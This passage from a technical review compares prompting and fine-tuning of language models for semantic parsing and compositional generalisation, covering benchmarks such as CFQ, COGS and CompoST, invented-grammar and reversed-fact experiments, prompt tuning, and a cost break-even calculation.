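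Codex's training on code and a vote over 16 outputs, which the full method didn't need, probably account for some of the result. Drozdov and colleagues had also simplified the output language. They spent about an hour replacing 52 property names, so that `ns:film.film.art_director.films_art_directed` became `art_directed`, and removed redundant conditions. The same changes moved a fine-tuned T5's scores by only one or two points, which fits the earlier finding that awkward notation hurts prompted models much more than trained ones.

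Codex might have seen CFQ in pretraining. Drozdov and colleagues think memorisation is an unlikely explanation, because plain prompting did worse and the intermediate sentences were new. The renamed properties are another reason to doubt it, since Codex couldn't have memorised answers in a notation the researchers had just made up.

### What COGS scores hide

A COGS score is hard to interpret without a breakdown by category. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026) points out that 18 of the 21 test categories only put a new word into a familiar structure, while the other three test new structures. A model that failed all three and got everything else right would score 86%. The fine-tuned models could therefore have scored 89% to 94% while doing very poorly on new structures, and Qiu and colleagues did find that these models struggled most with deep nesting. The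 99.2% from Drozdov and colleagues is more convincing, because even if all of the errors fell in the three structural categories, Codex would have got about 94% of those sentences right.

*ReCOGS* (2023) found that notational details of COGS formulas that don't affect meaning had a large effect on scores, and that models began to succeed on categories they had previously failed once those details changed. SLOG, a newer benchmark, adds 17 structural categories, including relative clauses and questions.

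### Reasoning models and newer tests

The 2022 conclusion that prompting does worse than much smaller trained models does not always hold. Drozdov and colleagues found a counterexample on CFQ, and asking GPT-3.5 for Python output, with a description in the prompt, raised its score on new SMCalFlow combinations from 7.9% to 66.5%. But newer results don't show that prompted models have stopped struggling with new combinations, and the evidence on reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, is less direct.

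Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno (2026), in *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength*, tested five models, including two reasoning models, o3-mini and a distilled DeepSeek-R1. The prompt described six people and their relationships and gave one worked example. The models had to turn a phrase such as "Amber's parent's friend" into the formula `friend(parent(amber))`, or name the person. They averaged 95.0% on writing the formula and 79.8% on naming the person.

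These formulas are much easier to write than SMCalFlow programs. They use only four relations, and in the plain version a model can get the answer by reordering the words and adding brackets. In a harder version, arbitrary letters stood for the names and relations, but the models still got about 93% of the formulas right, so they weren't just copying words.

Longer chains lowered accuracy for all five models. Average accuracy across both tasks fell from 93.0% with two relations to 82.4% with five. The two reasoning models scored about 91% overall, above Llama 3.3 70B (76.8%) but below GPT-4.1 (94.5%), which doesn't reason before answering. In the visual task in *COGITAO* (2025), two stronger reasoning models, Gemini 3 Pro and o3, did reasonably well on familiar transformations of coloured grids but much worse on new combinations of them.

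In *CompoST*, Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano (2025) tested language models on database queries. They generated questions about DBpedia, a database of facts from Wikipedia, so that every part of the longer test questions appeared in shorter training questions. One training question might ask who is married to Michelle Obama and is a parent of Malia Obama, and another might ask who is married to Marian Shields Robinson's child. The test question then asks who is married to Marian Shields Robinson's child and is a parent of Malia Obama.

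*CompoST* tested several prompting methods as well as fine-tuning. As the test questions moved further from the training examples, F1 fell from 0.45 to 0.26 and then to 0.09. Even when the input contained all the parts of the answer, F1 never rose above 0.57 on the easiest dataset. PaLM had the same difficulty with demonstrations from an oracle. The *CompoST* results date from July 2025, and current models may do better.

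Trained models have also improved since 2022. Fu and Liu fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on CFQ and averaged 81.1% on the MCD splits, compared with 53.4% for the much larger PaLM 62B, though the two studies used different test samples. Reinforcement learning raised the average to 83.9%. The fine-tuned models still made the errors Qiu and colleagues had described, filling wrong answers with fragments common in the training data, but reinforcement learning reduced this tendency. On the third MCD split, it raised accuracy on a single attempt from 77.9% to 83.4%, but hardly changed how often at least one of ten attempts was correct (83.3% and 83.6%). The fine-tuned model could already produce most of those new combinations, but it often ranked a more familiar one higher.

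## Given the same examples, is it better to prompt with them or to train on them?

When a model has to learn a fixed pattern, training on a set of examples usually works better than putting the same examples in the prompt, and the gap tends to widen as the set grows. Prompting can work better when there are only a few examples, or when the model has to use a fact differently from how the examples state it. Few studies control enough other variables to show either result, and the best-controlled ones don't involve real semantic parsing. At current prices, training an open model can pay for itself within a few hundred requests, not counting the developer's time.

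### Unequal models and familiar tests

Most comparisons of prompting and training vary more than the method. With the same 200 examples, prompted GPT-3 did slightly better on Overnight than fine-tuned BART, but it was about 430 times larger. Qiu and colleagues made a much fairer comparison by using PaLM models for both methods, though each prompt could hold only a small part of the labelled examples.

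Public test sets add another problem, because a model may have been pretrained on the answers. Ghosh and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B did much better than the other models on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs from 2018, whether they prompted it or trained it. Qwen2.5 came out in 2024, so its pretraining data may have included MNLI.

Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues' *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (2023) was an early attempt to compare the two methods fairly. Earlier studies had found that prompted models performed better than trained ones on unusual test data, but they had mostly compared GPT-3 with far smaller trained models. Mosbach and colleagues used seven sizes of OPT, a family of open models pretrained on the same text, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. At each size, they tested both methods with the same model and 16 labelled examples.

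The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Some test pairs were ordinary, and others were designed to mislead a model that relies only on shared words. For example, "The judge saw the lawyer" has the same words as "The lawyer saw the judge" but doesn't follow from it. Prompting and fine-tuning did about equally well on the ordinary pairs. On the misleading pairs, fine-tuning led by 12 points at 6.7 billion parameters and 11 points at 13 billion, but trailed by two points at 30 billion. When the examples came from MNLI instead of a smaller dataset, fine-tuning led by nine points at 6.7 billion and eight at 13 billion, and the two methods tied at 30 billion.

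Mosbach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning also beats prompting at 30 billion parameters, but this seems to depend on which version of the model they tested. A training run produces many versions, and choosing the one that does best on the trick pairs favours fine-tuning, whereas the scores above come from versions chosen on ordinary pairs. The researchers point out that 50 trick pairs are enough to find a good version, but that is three times as many labelled examples as the model trained on. The experiment also used only yes-or-no answers, so it didn't test whether a model can learn a notation.

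### Learning an invented grammar

Ghosh and colleagues avoided familiar tests by inventing languages that no model can have seen. Each language is a set of strings produced by a probabilistic grammar, in which a symbol can expand in several ways, each with a fixed probability. These rules come from the lower levels of their main grammar, with simpler names:

```
S -> X Z Y   |   Z Y X
X -> 3 1     |   1 2 3
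Y -> 6 5     |   6 4 5
Z -> 9 8 7   |   8 7
```

This small grammar produces 16 strings, all equally likely because each alternative has a probability of one half. One of them is 318765, which consists of 31, 87 and 65. Changing its last digit to 4 gives 318764, a near-miss that is illegal because no rule produces 64. But inserting a 4 before the final 5 gives 3187645, which is legal, so the researchers used a parser to check that every near-miss was illegal. The full grammar has more levels, and its strings average about 50 digits.

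Ghosh and colleagues gave each of the 18 models up to 1,024 strings from a language, either as training data or in a prompt without instructions. Some models had shorter context windows, so their prompts held fewer strings. For fine-tuning, the researchers made up to 50 passes over the strings and kept the best result. To give prompting a similar chance, they repeated the examples in the prompt, but this made the results worse.

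A model that has learned the language should find legal strings more probable than near-misses. Let ℓ(*s*) be the model's loss on a string, meaning the average of −log *p* over its tokens. If *s*⁺ is a random legal string and *s*⁻ a random near-miss with one edit, the score is

$$\text{AUC} = P\big(\ell(s^{+}) < \ell(s^{-})\big)$$

AUC is the fraction of pairs, each made of one legal string and one near-miss, in which the model gives the legal string the lower loss. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. If two legal strings have losses of 0.9 and 1.1, and two near-misses have losses of 1.0 and 1.3, the model ranks three of the four pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75. The loss on legal strings alone would be misleading, because near-misses also became more probable as the models saw more examples.

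With enough examples, such as 512, fine-tuning took every model above 0.99. Prompting depended much more on the model:

| Model family | Prompted, up to 32 examples | Fine-tuned, average over 1 to 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Mistral | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Llama 2 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| OPT | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Pythia | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3 | 0.59 | 0.88 |

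The two columns exaggerate the difference because the fine-tuned averages include results from much larger sets of examples. When both methods used the same number of examples, fine-tuning still led in most models, and its lead grew as examples were added. But prompting came close in Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B. Newer models weren't always better at learning from a prompt, since Llama 2 7B beat Llama 3.1 8B.

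Longer prompts didn't solve the problem. Ghosh and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B prompts of up to 1,536 strings, or about 77,000 tokens. Both models stopped improving before their context windows were full, and eventually got worse.

Fine-tuning lost its advantage when the researchers changed the rules after the models had learned them and gave no examples of the new ones. In one altered language, the symbol X could produce 132. The two methods performed similarly, doing well when only one rule had changed and badly when more had. A developer who changes the output notation therefore can't count on either method to adapt without new examples.

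Ghosh and colleagues also tested the effect of the symbols separately from that of the grammar, which the studies of output languages had not done. They kept the rules the same but replaced the digits with letters, or with tokens that rarely occur in pretraining text. For Qwen2.5-7B, this affected prompting more than fine-tuning, and prompting did worst with the rare tokens. Unfamiliar tokens can therefore worsen a prompted model's performance even when the syntax stays the same. The effect may be smaller for real notations, because their unusual names, such as `NextDOW`, usually consist of familiar tokens.

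None of the models had more than 13 billion parameters or had been trained to follow instructions, so the results may not apply to the models that most developers now prompt. Ghosh and colleagues expect larger models to improve with both methods, leaving fine-tuning ahead. Their results make that less certain. Larger models within a family often learned better from a prompt but not from fine-tuning, which already gave near-perfect scores. A much larger prompted model might therefore catch up on this test.

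### Facts that models can use in only one direction

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, got nearly the opposite result with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They either fine-tuned the model on invented facts or put the facts in its prompt, then asked it questions whose answers followed from those facts.

One dataset describes fictional celebrities. A model might learn that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time", then have to pick the film's director from four names. Gemini got almost every question right with the whole dataset in the prompt, but almost none right after fine-tuning, far below the 25% expected from guessing. During training, it had seen the correct names only before their descriptions, while other celebrities' names also appeared after theirs. It always chose one of those other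 names.

Prompting also did much better on syllogisms. Given "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model had to conclude that all troff are yomp. Prompting had a smaller lead on a larger set of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, all with invented names. The prompt contained only an eighth of the documents, because Gemini did worse when it was longer. Fine-tuning did better than chance on reversed facts here, perhaps because other facts in the training set pointed to the same answer.

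Lampinen and colleagues fixed much of fine-tuning's weakness by adding to its training data. They had a prompted model write reversals and other conclusions from the training facts, then trained on those as well. The fine-tuned model often beat prompting. This resembles training a tagger on labels from a prompted model, except that the prompted model adds conclusions rather than more labelled inputs.

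These results are compatible with the ones on invented grammars because the tests measured different abilities. Ghosh and colleagues tested whether a model had learned the pattern in its examples, while Lampinen and colleagues tested whether it could rearrange or combine facts. Semantic parsing mostly requires learning the pattern, since the parser maps requests to parses in both training and use.

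Documentation may be an exception. It usually gives a function's name and then describes it, whereas a parser has to start from a description, such as "my boss", and find the name. A model fine-tuned on the documentation alone might fail at this, as it did with the film directors. None of these studies tested this, but the risk is a good reason to keep documentation in the prompt or to train on requests that use each function.

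Lampinen and colleagues also ran a small experiment that is closer to semantic parsing. They invented an operation on mathematical expressions, loosely modelled on taking a derivative. Here is one input with its correct output:

```
(35**x)*(sin(x))  =>  (sin(x))*(35**x) + (x**35)*(meep(x))
```

The rule for a product swaps the two factors, then adds the product of their transformed versions. An exponential such as `35**x` becomes `x**35`, and `sin` becomes `meep`. Prompting generally did better with few examples but hardly improved with more, while fine-tuning kept improving, which fits the pattern with the grammars. But the scores measured overlap with the correct output, so a model could get credit for an expression that was partly wrong.

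Model size and vocabulary mattered in both studies. With a smaller Gemini model of 8 billion parameters, prompting did worse than fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words also made prompting much less accurate with the larger model. Lampinen and colleagues tested only these two Gemini models, which are now old and don't reason before answering.

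### Training only a prompt

A developer with a small set of examples can use prompt tuning, a middle option between leaving the model alone and changing all of it. Prompt tuning trains only a short series of input vectors. Schucher and colleagues compared it with full fine-tuning in the same T5 models. In the table, the models write meaning representations without a grammar constraint. Scores are execution accuracy for Overnight and exact match for TOPv2.

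| Model and labelled examples | Fine-tuned | Prompt-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| T5-small, Overnight, 200 per domain | 64.1% | 46.3% |
| T5-large, Overnight, 200 per domain | 66.1% | 68.5% |
| T5-xl, Overnight, 200 per domain | 64.7% | 70.9% |
| T5-large, TOPv2, 10 per intent or slot | 48.6% | 63.4% |
| T5-large, TOPv2, 25 per intent or slot | 59.3% | 69.1% |
| T5-large, TOPv2, 500 per intent or slot | 74.8% | 79.8% |

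Prompt tuning did far worse than fine-tuning with the smallest model but six points better with the largest. On TOPv2, it led by 15 points with the fewest examples and by five with the most. A likely reason is that fine-tuning adjusts billions of parameters and can easily overfit a few hundred examples, while prompt tuning trains only a short series of vectors, which can't memorise as much.

Fine-tuning may also have done worse than it could have. On Overnight, fine-tuned T5-xl scored slightly lower than the smaller fine-tuned T5-large. On TOPv2, with 25 examples of each label, a fine-tuned BART parser from earlier work scored 63.7%, four points above fine-tuned T5. Prompt tuning beat that parser by about five points, compared with about ten for fine-tuned T5.

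The trained vectors also helped large models with unfamiliar notation. Switching from canonical utterances to meaning representations lowered prompt-tuned T5-small's score on Overnight by 17.5 points, but T5-xl's by only 3.4. With a grammar constraint, T5-xl lost 2.8 points, while GPT-3 with ordinary demonstrations lost nearly 12. However, prompt tuning needs more computation than fine-tuning to reach its best score. It is also unreliable on some tasks, since Qiu and colleagues found that it did well on new combinations in GeoQuery but badly on those in SMCalFlow-CS.

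### Training a model to use demonstrations

A fine-tuned parser could pick up a new function without retraining if it could still learn from demonstrations, but ordinary fine-tuning often weakens this ability. Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Matters*, studied a way to keep it, which is to put demonstrations in the input during training. If *D*ᵢ is the set of demonstrations shown with training example *i*, training minimises

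$$-\log p_{\theta}(y_i \mid x_i, D_i)$$

The demonstrations *D*ᵢ are usually drawn at random. Random demonstrations rarely help with the request, so the model gradually stops using them. On BIRD's database questions, a model trained this way did worse than one trained without demonstrations when the prompt contained a question very similar to the one being asked.

Training only with similar demonstrations causes different problems. On Spanish, German and French requests from MTOP, a model trained this way did worse when the prompt contained nothing close to the request. Malu and colleagues found that it was also more likely to copy on translation tasks. They tested this by shuffling the demonstrations' answers, so that a near-copy of the input was paired with the wrong answer, and checking whether the model reproduced an answer from some other demonstration.

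Their solution is to mix the two kinds of training. Some inputs come with random demonstrations, some with the most similar ones, and some with one similar demonstration among random ones. The last kind trains the model to find the useful demonstration. They also sometimes add a paraphrase of the request with its correct answer, in case the labelled pool contains nothing close enough. The mixed model had the best accuracy on BIRD at every level of similarity, and matched or beat the others on MTOP.

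This method could suit an assistant whose users correct its mistakes. Each correction would go into the labelled pool, where the retriever could find it when someone made a similar request. But Malu and colleagues used models of at most 8 billion parameters and no more than five demonstrations, so it isn't clear how the method would work with long prompts. The demonstrations also increase the computation needed for both training and use. With five in the input, the model processes about six times as much text per training example.

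### When does training pay for itself?

Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* now lists prices for both methods on the same open model, Qwen3.5-9B. Input tokens cost $0.30 per million, or $0.06 if they are already in a cache, and training costs $1.463 per million tokens. A cache stores the work of processing the start of a prompt, so it helps when every request begins with the same demonstrations.

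Suppose a developer has 500 labelled examples of 50 tokens each, or 25,000 tokens in total. Putting them all in the prompt adds 0.75 cents to each request, or 0.15 cents with caching. Training on them for ten passes takes 250,000 tokens and costs 37 cents. These figures leave out the rest of the input and the output, which cost the same either way.

If there are *n* examples of *L* tokens, *E* training passes, and prices *c* per token, training has paid for itself after *N* requests:

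$$N = \frac{E\,n\,L\,c_{\text{train}}}{n\,L\,c_{\text{input}}} = \frac{E\,c_{\text{train}}}{c_{\text{input}}}$$

The number and length of the examples cancel out, so with ten training passes the break-even point is 49 requests without caching and 244 with it, whether the developer has 50 examples or 5,000. Ten passes is a reasonable guess, since the models Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned typically did best after 7 to 37 passes, depending on the model family.

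The formula changes when a retriever picks a few demonstrations from a large pool, because training uses the whole pool but each prompt contains only a small part of it. For a pool the size of MTOP's training set, the numbers look like this:

| Qwen3.5-9B | Training | Demonstrations, per request | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 examples in every prompt, no cache | $0.37 | 0.75 cents | 49 requests |
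| 500 examples in every prompt, cached | $0.37 | 0.15 cents | 244 requests |
| The same, with 20 training runs to find good settings | $7.32 | 0.15 cents | about 4,900 requests |
| 8 examples retrieved from 15,700, no cache | $11.48 | 0.012 cents | about 96,000 requests |

Training costs so little here that the developer's time will usually be the larger expense. If setting up, testing and maintaining the trained model takes $1,000 worth of work, the break-even point against the cached prompt rises from 244 requests to about 667,000. An assistant with 10,000 requests a day would reach that in just over two months, but a small internal tool might never reach it.

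The more common choice is between training a small open model and prompting a stronger commercial one. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Sol at $2.00 per million input tokens, or $0.10 for cached ones. Over 10,000 requests, the 500 demonstrations would cost $500 without caching and $25 with it, plus about six cents each time the system has to cache the prompt again. The same cached demonstrations would cost $15 with Qwen3.5-9B, so the commercial model costs less than twice as much for this part of the prompt.

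A trained Qwen3.5-9B would still be far cheaper than either. Parsing 10,000 requests with it would cost about 30 cents, assuming 20 tokens per request and 30 per parse. The same requests and parses would add $3.40 to the cost of using GPT-6.2 Sol, and more if it reasons at length before answering. Training GPT-6.2 Sol isn't possible because OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new users and lists it only for two deprecated models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini.
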